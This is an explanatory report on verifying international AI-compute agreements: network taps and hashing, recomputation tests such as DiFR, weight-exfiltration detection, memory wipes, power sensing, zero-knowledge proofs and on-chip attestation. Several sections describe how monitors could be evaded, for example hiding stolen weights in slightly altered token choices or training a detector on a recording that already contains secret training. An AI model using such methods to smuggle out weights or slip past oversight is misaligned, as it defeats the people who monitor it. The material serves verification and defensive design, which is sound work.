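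Proposals for US law show a similar divide. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporary pause on improving frontier models as the simplest option, and one the US government could impose with little preparation. Another option would require a company to reserve 70% of its computing power for outside users and 25% for safety work whose code and results it must publish. A third would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set period, such as nine months, had passed since it finished training.

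Lifland and colleagues would use independent auditors with extensive access inside a company to check how it divides its computing power. In the United States, the auditors and the company would be subject to the same government. Under an agreement with China, some of the auditors might work for the rival country.

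## Monitoring devices added to existing data centers

A verifier could find out what a rack was computing, which a traffic cap cannot show, by having a device record the traffic and later checking a sample of it. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper describes how to retrofit this equipment to data centers and chips already in use. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months rather than years, and expects companies and governments to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors.

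### One request through the system

The monitored chips sit inside a perimeter, which can enclose just a few hundred chips if they only answer users. Every cable that crosses the perimeter passes through a network tap. Taps are a mature product. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 of them to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange.

1. The request passes through the tap on its way to the chips, and the summary passes through it on the way back. Both are mixed in with other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic.
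2. The tap divides this stream into blocks and computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each block. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber that splits in two, so the verifier and the prover receive identical copies. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
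4. The prover keeps the original data and a list of what each run of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must load the matching data into the secure evaluation environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the prover's own facility, along with details of the model and software it used.
6. The computers hash the data again and compare the result with the hash from the tap. They then rerun the request on the declared model, see whether it produces the same summary, and check that the rules allow both the model and the use.
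7. If the computers agree, the environment releases their verdict. When nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only that the hashes it picked were in order.

The prover fails the check if a record is missing or does not match its hash. If a rerun gives a different summary, the cause could be a technical fault, so the two sides would have to investigate.

These checks establish that the sampled requests were genuine. To conclude that the chips did nothing else, the verifier also needs to know how much computing the declared requests required. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* argues that if enough samples pass, the cluster would not have had the time or spare capacity for hidden work. That is true only if the declared requests kept the chips busy.

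Much of the traffic through the tap is unrelated to users' requests, and Cankaya asks engineers how much of it the prover could realistically explain. Training is also harder to record than inference, because the verifier would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster cables between its chips. Those taps would probably have to record random samples.

### Equipment that only one side trusts

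The tap and the evaluation environment handle the prover's secrets, and the verifier relies on them for accurate results, so both sides must be able to trust the hardware. A chip that both governments trusted would meet this need, but Cankaya considers such a chip close to impossible. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

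In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own devices and watches what the other side's devices send out. Both sides need to trust only parts simple enough to inspect, such as the fiber splitter, which can be just two strands of glass fused together.

For example, the verifier supplies the tap, so the prover worries that the tap might hide stolen data in the timing of its signals or in some property of the light. The prover therefore places its own device on the line that carries the hashes. This device receives each hash and sends it out again as a fresh signal. The verifier worries in turn that the device might alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment, which checks that they are unchanged.

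The evaluation environment contains at least three computers from different suppliers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and the environment releases a verdict only if they all agree. A sabotaged computer could block a verdict but not forge one. A deliberate failure could also send a one-bit signal, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

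Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each side therefore pairs them with a small, simple device of its own. The device sends the AI chip the user's request but not the prover's recorded answer, so a compromised chip cannot fake a match by copying it. The device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one itself.

Ordinary network traffic also contains random numbers, and whichever side chooses them could hide a message in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes that each side commit to a number before seeing the other's, and that the gateway use the combined result. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with a modest budget for parts.

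### Why repeated computations differ

Recomputation is complicated by the fact that an honest rerun often gives a slightly different answer. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

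AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on how many other users' requests they are processing at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

Models also normally choose their words partly at random. The model scores every possible next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. If the prover records the seed, the verifier can recreate the random numbers. If the prover is honest, only rounding can then make the verifier's result differ from the prover's, and only when two tokens are almost tied.

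DiFR turns this into a test. The verifier feeds the request and the complete answer into a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast per token as generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier compares the prover's token with the one the trusted copy would have chosen. A match scores zero, and a mismatch scores higher the further the prover's token was from being chosen. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs.

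Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens from each model in each of nine setups. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they secretly replaced a model with a compressed version that stores each weight in four bits, 300 tokens were enough to detect the swap almost perfectly at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the test could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest runs came from a mixture of chip types.

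In another version, the prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. This version needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit model. But a prover could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and produce a valid fingerprint, so the fingerprint does not show that the model wrote the text.

### How much could hide in the differences

A cheat can hide data in the kind of small differences that also occur without cheating. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has taken over a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights by choosing slightly different words in ordinary answers. A state could use the same method to get the results of forbidden work past a network tap.

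In Rinberg and colleagues' prototype, one server logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated second server reruns a random selection. The prototype calculates how likely each token was, given the seed, and treats a token as dangerous if it was both unlikely and far down the model's own ranking. They tested it on 500 prompts with several models of up to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, they calculated that an attacker trying to avoid detection could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction.

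The prototype protects a company that trusts its own logs and checking server. A verifier could not trust either one if the prover owned it, so the taps, hashes and shared evaluation environment would have to make up for this.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. Honest reruns of four models disagreed on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. An alarm triggered by the first token that Rinberg's method classified as dangerous went off for at least 98% of honest servers over 250 answers. This tested one way to use the method, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for many tokens.

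Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a test that accumulates evidence across answers and keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seeds, usually within 6 to 14 answers, but missed some slow leaks by attackers who did. These misses matter more for an agreement than for a company's own security, because a cheating prover would run the servers and know every seed.

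### The burden of exact reproduction

If reruns matched exactly, these hiding places would disappear. One objection is that requiring exact matches would burden every workload, even though the verifier would check only a tiny share of them. An earlier fix made results independent of how many requests the chips were processing at once, but it slowed processing by about 20%.

Cankaya (2026) replies in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the prover can leave its computations unchanged and record how it ran them. Using unmodified software, Cankaya got results identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the software, the weights, how the chips divided the work, and the number of requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a service is running, so the prover would have to log one extra number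 per step.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips. In a test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three high-end processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many when imitating the rounding.

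This answers the objection well for inference on NVIDIA chips, which is all that Cankaya tested. Some software for compressed models and for training adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The prover would have to replace it with predictable versions, which already exist for training. The imitation program also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design that most leading models use. The prover would also have to store its recorded traffic, or be able to recreate it exactly, for as long as the agreement required.

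### How many checks are enough

The verifier can check only a small sample, so the agreement needs a rule for its size. Suppose that a share *p* of the records breaks the rules. One random check misses the violations with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

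For the earlier example of 300 checks and a 1% violation, this is about 95%. Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes:

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A violation that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to catch. The formula depends on several assumptions:

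- **The records are complete.** Work that never passed through a tap has no chance of selection.
- **The prover cannot predict the selection or change a record afterwards.** The hashes prevent later changes, but the verifier has to keep its choices secret until the traffic is on record.
- **Each check recognizes any violation it examines.** If it does so only half the time, 300 checks catch a 1% violation 78% of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%.
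- **The share of records reflects the size of the violation.** If the prover logged a month of secret training as one job among a million, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it. Cankaya therefore suggests sampling individual steps of a computation, which are much smaller and more uniform than whole jobs.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, 300 checks of an honest prover will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A 1% error rate is normal in research on these methods, but an agreement would need a much lower rate or a second, more accurate test for flagged records.

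### Checking what the machines hold

A rerun shows that a declared answer is genuine, but the same machine could also be storing a secret model. A memory challenge tests whether the machine's memory holds the data that the prover says it does. The verifier asks for a randomly chosen piece of that data and times the response. The machine can read its own memory in at most about 0.2 microseconds, whereas fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds, so a late answer suggests that the data was somewhere else.

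In a verified memory wipe, the machine fills all its memory with random data that it cannot compress, and the verifier asks for pieces of that data. If the answers are correct and on time, the memory has no room for anything else. The prover then reloads the approved model. The wipe removes hidden models and any results of secret work stored since the last wipe.

The wipe has to be nearly total because a model could fit in a small unwiped portion of memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the example of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, where a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005% of the total. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's.

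A related method tests whether a chip is busy. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the verifier gives the chip a matrix multiplication and times the answer. The multiplication is large enough to occupy the whole chip and hard to pass to another machine in time, but the verifier can check the answer with little computation. A chip that is secretly doing other work should answer late. Together with reruns of the declared requests, this test could help show how much of a cluster's capacity the prover has accounted for.

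### Measuring electric current

Power sensors do not need access to the data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around a cable supplying an H200, a high-end NVIDIA chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, ran one or sat idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted activities (inference and idling). The detector was meant to flag anything that looked different, so it did not need examples of every way to cheat.

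The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to combine readings over longer periods or across many chips.

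According to Kimpson, two other studies in 2026 trained detectors on labeled examples of training and inference, and the detectors were 97% and 98% accurate. Detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises the detectors had not encountered, but one study raised it back to at least 98% by adding a second test.

Kimpson's approach has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the detector may raise constant alarms, and they will notice the mistake. But if the prover secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training. In one test, detection of one kind of hidden training dropped to zero when training made up only 5% of the recording used to set the alarm level. Kimpson also used a single chip and a very small model, and did not test a prover who adapts the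 disguise to evade the detector.

Even so, the sensor could help inspectors find hidden training runs that taps cannot detect. A run that sends nothing out of the cluster still draws current, so inspectors could use the sensor's readings to choose which machines to check with a memory challenge.

### Amodo's pilot

No published trial has yet combined these parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200 chips, but gives no results. Amodo is working separately on power analysis, memory wipes and hashing network traffic, and it hosted the chip that Kimpson measured. According to Cankaya, Amodo is also studying whether simple fiber splitters work at the speeds of the newest cables, which will help determine whether taps can soon cover training.

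The pilot's most useful results would be the share of a real rack's traffic that recomputation can explain over several weeks and the number of false alarms. Because the pilot uses DiFR, it will probably leave some differences unexplained even when the operator is honest. Cankaya's exact method would need a separate trial under the same conditions.

The pilot will also provide little evidence about leaks unless someone tries to get data out of the rack without using the tapped cables. Cankaya's design depends entirely on preventing such leaks, and Cankaya lists them as an open risk. Nobody has published a test of how much hidden work a prover could run by using them, or of defenses cheap enough to install in every data center.

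### Would this slow training?

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer also sets thresholds for how well these methods would have to work against a developer who has hidden 5% of its chips. Because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, the developer could generate attempts at tasks on its declared chips and use the hidden ones to update the model. Clymer thinks that meeting any one of three thresholds would probably make this impractical with current methods:

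| Measure | Threshold | Why it would work | Published results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account for the computing or memory in use | More than 95% | The unexplained remainder would be no larger than the hidden 5% | No demonstration at this level |
| Wipe memory | Every few minutes | Sending a 3-gigabyte model to a rack at 100 kilobytes a second takes 8 hours | Estimates of tens of minutes per wipe, or hours with drives |
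| Limit unexplained output | Below 0.01% | The developer could get out only one attempt in 10,000 | Below 0.5% in Rinberg's prototype; exact matches in Cankaya's tests, but not on live traffic |

When Clymer wrote the analysis, prototypes left about 1% of output unexplained, which is too much because a developer could keep the best 1% of the attempts and learn almost as well from those. Clymer later added that memory challenges and recomputation would probably work, and expected prototypes of some of the measures within months. Rinberg and colleagues halved the unexplained share, but it is still 50 times too high. Cankaya's exact method is the most promising because, if it worked at full scale, it would leave no unexplained differences in the model's answers. Other traffic leaving the cluster would still need to be explained.

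The thresholds also apply only to slowing frontier training and would not be enough for a stricter agreement. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, accounting for 95% of the computing leaves the equivalent of 5,000 chips unexplained. If those chips could communicate freely, they could reach MIRI's draft limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days at the rate assumed earlier. Enforcing a limit like that would require accounting for much more than 95% of the computing, or keeping the traffic caps in place as well.

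Retrofitted monitoring as a whole is at stage 2 on the readiness scale. The evidence for recomputation comes from measurements by Karvonen and colleagues, Rinberg and colleagues, and Cankaya, and the evidence for power sensors comes from Kimpson's study. The treaty version of the network tap and the secure evaluation environment exist only as designs, and Cankaya describes Amodo's first experiments with memory wipes as early work in progress. Amodo's pilot could move retrofitted monitoring to stage 3.

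## Cryptographic proofs of what was computed

The secure evaluation environment is a delicate part of retrofitted monitoring because computers supplied by a rival state have to process the prover's records. A zero-knowledge proof could replace it. The prover uses its own machines to produce a file that proves a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the verifier can check the file on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's design would use such proofs instead if they became practical. It would still need network taps, since the proofs have to refer to what the chips actually sent and received.

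### What a proof establishes

For a language model, the statement to be proved is roughly "the model I committed to, given this input, produced this output." The prover first commits to the weights by giving the verifier a hash of them. It then writes the model's whole calculation as equations, using tables of permitted values for steps that are hard to express as equations. Finally, it proves that all the equations hold.

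Checking billions of equations one by one would take longer than rerunning the model. Most of the work in a model is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a huge sum in a few rounds. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 17, but claims that the total is 18.

1. The verifier asks for the subtotals of the two halves, written as a straight line whose value is the first subtotal at 0 and the second at 1. The true subtotals are 8 and 9, so the true line is 8 + *x*. The prover needs subtotals that add up to 18, so it sends 8 + 2*x*, for 8 and 10.
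2. The verifier picks a random value of *x*, say 5. The false line gives 18 and the true line gives 13. The prover now has to defend another false number.
3. They repeat this within the halves until one value is left, which the verifier checks against the commitment. The lie shows up there.

Two different lines meet at one point at most, so a cheating prover goes undetected only if the verifier picks that point. Real systems choose from an enormous range, about 2¹²⁴ values in the system that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The prover can also generate the random choices by hashing its own earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a single file.

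A valid proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a rerun that nearly matches. But it covers only the computation in the statement, so it reveals nothing about work the prover never declared. It also doesn't show where the work took place. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a proof establishes only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation. A state could answer its users from a hidden cluster and secretly train a model on the declared one. The verifier still needs inspections, taps and memory challenges to account for the chips.

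### How fast proving has become

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proving is slow. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on larger whole numbers. The prover must also commit to every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. Solberg counts about 600 billion for one text of 16,384 tokens. Storing and moving this much data can take as much effort as the arithmetic.

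ZKML, an early system from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, took about an hour to prove one output of an 81-million-weight version of GPT-2. The group's later *ZKTorch* (2025) can handle 61 common types of model layer. At a May 2026 workshop summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), group member Bing-Jyue Chen reported that the group's latest time for GPT-2 was 1.5 seconds per token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. Xia and colleagues list two other systems that need less than half a second, though on different hardware.

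Proving has sped up just as quickly for large models. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, or about 2.6 tokens a second. By August 2026, the startup Attestable could prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. The company calls these alpha results and limits each text to about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

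The largest model whose inference has been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system that produced the proofs, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check.

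That is still about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving everything a fleet of 200,000 chips produced would take more than 14 million additional chips, so an agreement would have to rely on samples.

### A budget for random proofs

Cankaya estimated what verifiers could learn from proofs of a random sample of requests, using the 2024 zkLLM result of 803 seconds per proof. At that speed, one GPU makes about 108 proofs a day and 100 GPUs make about 10,800. If the verifier picks the requests at random and every proof passes, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that less than 3/10,800, or 0.028%, of the declared requests broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, the fleet has 200,000 chips and answers 17 billion requests a day, so the 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of the fleet and would check one request in 1.6 million.

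The same sum with the figures from November 2026 gives much lower limits:

| System | Model | Tokens per proof | GPU-seconds per proof | Proofs a day on 100 GPUs | Upper limit on violations if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 | 10,800 | 0.028% |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 | 93,400 | 0.0032% |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | 1,024 | 9.3 | 928,000 | 0.00032% |

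For Cankaya's fleet, the 2024 limit allows up to 4.7 million bad requests a day, and the FlashProve limit allows about 55,000. Cost is also a minor obstacle. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents, so 93,400 proofs a day would cost about $6,000.

Solberg says that, by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after the preceding text. The 0.00032% limit in the FlashProve row therefore applies to single tokens rather than to whole answers, and only if the service always picks the top-ranked token, which most services do not. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole answer, including any random choice of words, so its row is the better guide to what a verifier could establish today.

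Larger models will take longer to prove. Based on zkLLM's results, Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger takes ten times as long. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found a similar pattern for a related kind of proof, with proving time growing 8.3-fold as models grew 104-fold, from 125 million to 13 billion weights. But for zkLLMPoT's models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, more than half of the time went to a step called softmax, whose proving time depends mainly on the length of the text. As models grow, multiplying by the weights should take up more of the total, so proving time may rise more steeply than Cankaya assumes. If it rose in proportion to size, 100 GPUs at the 2024 speed could produce only about 108 proofs a day for a model 100 times larger than zkLLM's, and the limit would be nearly 3%.

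### The proved model is rarely the served model

A more serious problem than speed is that most of these systems prove a different calculation from the one that produced the user's answer. Companies run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, but provers such as Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard test text, Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the disagreements were independent, even a 20-token answer would match all the way through only about 5% of the time, so an honest company could not prove most of the answers it had already sent.

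It could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone. The loss of quality seems small. Solberg tested two newer models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But every company would have to change the software in its data centers before the agreement took effect, whereas Cankaya's exact reruns don't change the computation.

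Song tries to prove the floating-point calculation itself. The system records the service's intermediate results, picks some at random, and proves that each is within the rounding error allowed for that step. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. But at the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computing behind every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes each proof 6.6 times as much work. Song also leaves out some elaborate ways of cheating as unlikely in a commercial service, but a state might well try them. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

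### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as long-running, often randomized, and dependent at each step on all earlier steps. For every step, a proof has to cover the model's output, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the change itself. It must also link each step to the next, perhaps millions of times, with the work spread over thousands of chips.

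Researchers have proved individual steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. For full training, Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, so proving that run in real time would have taken about 8 billion H100s. Even at VeriLoRA's overhead, it would have taken about 16 million.

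One shortcut is to prove something about the finished model instead of its training. zkLLMPoT proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion weights, it takes 131 seconds for the parts of the calculation it covers. Because this approach examines only the finished model, the time it takes does not depend on how long training took, but the proof also cannot show that training stayed under a limit.

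Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving random steps of a run:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, its chips publish hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. Network taps hash the traffic between servers, so that the developer cannot invent a run that never took place.
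3. The verifier names a step at random. The developer reruns it from saved weights and proves that the results match the hashes and follow the declared procedure.

The proofs could also enforce a rule throughout the run, such as a cap on the total number of operations. That would let a verifier check the third example claim, "this training run stayed under a limit", without seeing the model's design. The proofs would not show whether the developer kept training the model elsewhere.

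Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of making the proofs. Most of the increase comes from requiring the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. They expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The central problem is how to match the data on the cables to the developer's records. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, so it excludes most current frontier training. The "is possible" in the paper's title is best read as an argument that there is no fundamental obstacle.

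### Secrets and software errors

These proofs are attractive because no chip trusted by the verifier handles the prover's secrets. Each state can write its own proof software and inspect the other's, which it cannot do with an advanced chip. This is a large part of the case for funding cryptography first.

The secrecy is incomplete in practice. In many systems, including zkLLM, the equations depend on the model's architecture, so the verifier has to know details that developers guard closely, such as the number of layers. Cankaya cites a method that hides everything except the model's approximate size, but it works on image-recognition networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the architecture private, and Song has left most of that problem for later.

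Some of the fastest methods also reveal parts of the model. Sable is fast partly because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret model's weights. The 100 GPUs in the table would produce that many in about five hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the prover's work to milliseconds by opening only a few random paths through the network, but each proof includes the weights along those paths.

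The software can also have bugs. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12. If the prime were 7, the false equation 3 × 4 = 5 would hold, because 12 is 7 + 5. If a programmer lets any value in the model grow past the prime, someone can change the calculation and still produce a valid proof. Sable's arithmetic wraps around at about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a large model come close to that, so Solberg had to prove a limit on the values at every step.

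Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and does not reveal secret data. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that makes the proofs has had no such checking, and an error in it could expose the weights. These gaps look easier to close than the equivalent gaps in hardware, since both states can read the code and write their own versions.

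Proofs of inference are at stage 2 on the readiness scale. FlashProve and Sable prove the outputs of large models on real hardware, but no published trial has linked such proofs to traffic recorded by a verifier's tap. Proofs of whole training runs are at stage 1, because nobody has yet built the proof system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe.

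## Security features built into AI chips

FlashProve needs 72 times as much GPU time to prove an answer as to produce it. A chip that could accurately report its own work would need almost no extra computing, because signing a short statement takes a fraction of a second. It would also have direct access to the computation, which a verifier using taps and power meters has to infer from outside. Baker and colleagues consider this the main advantage of on-chip verification. The difficulty is that the prover owns the chip, and a company in one of the rival states probably designed it.

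### How a chip can report what it ran

Secure boot controls which software a chip starts with. The chip's designer holds a private key, a secret number that produces digital signatures. The chip contains a public key that can check those signatures but not create them. When the chip powers on, a small program fixed in it at the factory checks the signature on the firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) and blocks the firmware from running if the signature is wrong.

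Attestation shows an outsider which firmware a chip has loaded. The chip hashes the firmware and signs the hash with its own private key, which the chip's owner should not be able to read. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) gives the example of proving that a device is a genuine NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates.

Confidential computing extends this to the program. The chip isolates and encrypts the running program so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it, and the attestation then covers the program's code as well. Rivals could use this to test a secret model:

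1. Both sides read the test program in advance and agree on its hash.
2. The prover encrypts its model, and the verifier encrypts its test questions, so that only this program on this chip can decrypt them.
3. The program hashes the model's weights and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a certificate containing the program's hash, the model's hash and the result.

If the chips that serve users issued similar certificates, the verifier could compare the deployed model's hash with the one from the test. A match would support the claim that the deployed model is the one that was tested, without a rerun. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing for safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They also report that a limited system for certifying how a model was trained is already open source.

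A certificate shows that a chip did one piece of work, but it can't rule out other work, because the prover could run a secret job and delete its certificate. Baker and colleagues therefore propose logging every job with firmware that the owner cannot remove. The chip could have a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, which would let the verifier check that the logging firmware was always present. The verifier would also have to interpret the logs, which is hard if the prover disguises a model's weights as other data.

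### What is on sale and what is missing

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) described NVIDIA's confidential computing as an early-access product that worked only within a single server. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as the first system to extend confidential computing to a whole rack. It encrypts the connections between 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Partners were due to start selling it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Huawei and Google have also built or announced versions of confidential computing for their own chips.

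These products mainly protect a customer's secrets from the company that owns the machines. Under an agreement, the verifier would instead need protection from an owner who wants to falsify the record. A large training run also needs many racks. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 228 racks of this size, and the verifier would need a continuous record covering all of them. Aarne proposes linking the attestations of every device in a data center and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Aarne says that much of the technology exists, but that states cannot write an agreement around it until someone sets precise standards.

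The security record of such features is mixed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in confidential computing and related technologies, counting both its own and AMD's. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple's record is more encouraging, since publicly known ways around secure boot now work only on iPhones whose software is several years out of date. But updates cannot repair a flaw in a chip's permanent circuits. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that NVIDIA's AI chips had no separate region reserved for security and that the company did not pay outsiders to report flaws.

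### Checking where a chip is

The chip's private key can also support a rough location check. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) describes a check that uses a "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

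Suppose a company declares that its chips are in southern Malaysia, close to a landmark in Singapore. A chip smuggled to Shanghai, 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to the landmark over fiber. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a computer near the landmark.

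Timing a chip's reply can show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not whether it is in a declared data center or a hidden one in the next city. Each extra millisecond of signing time or network delay adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. A chip that never goes online cannot reply, although the lack of a reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

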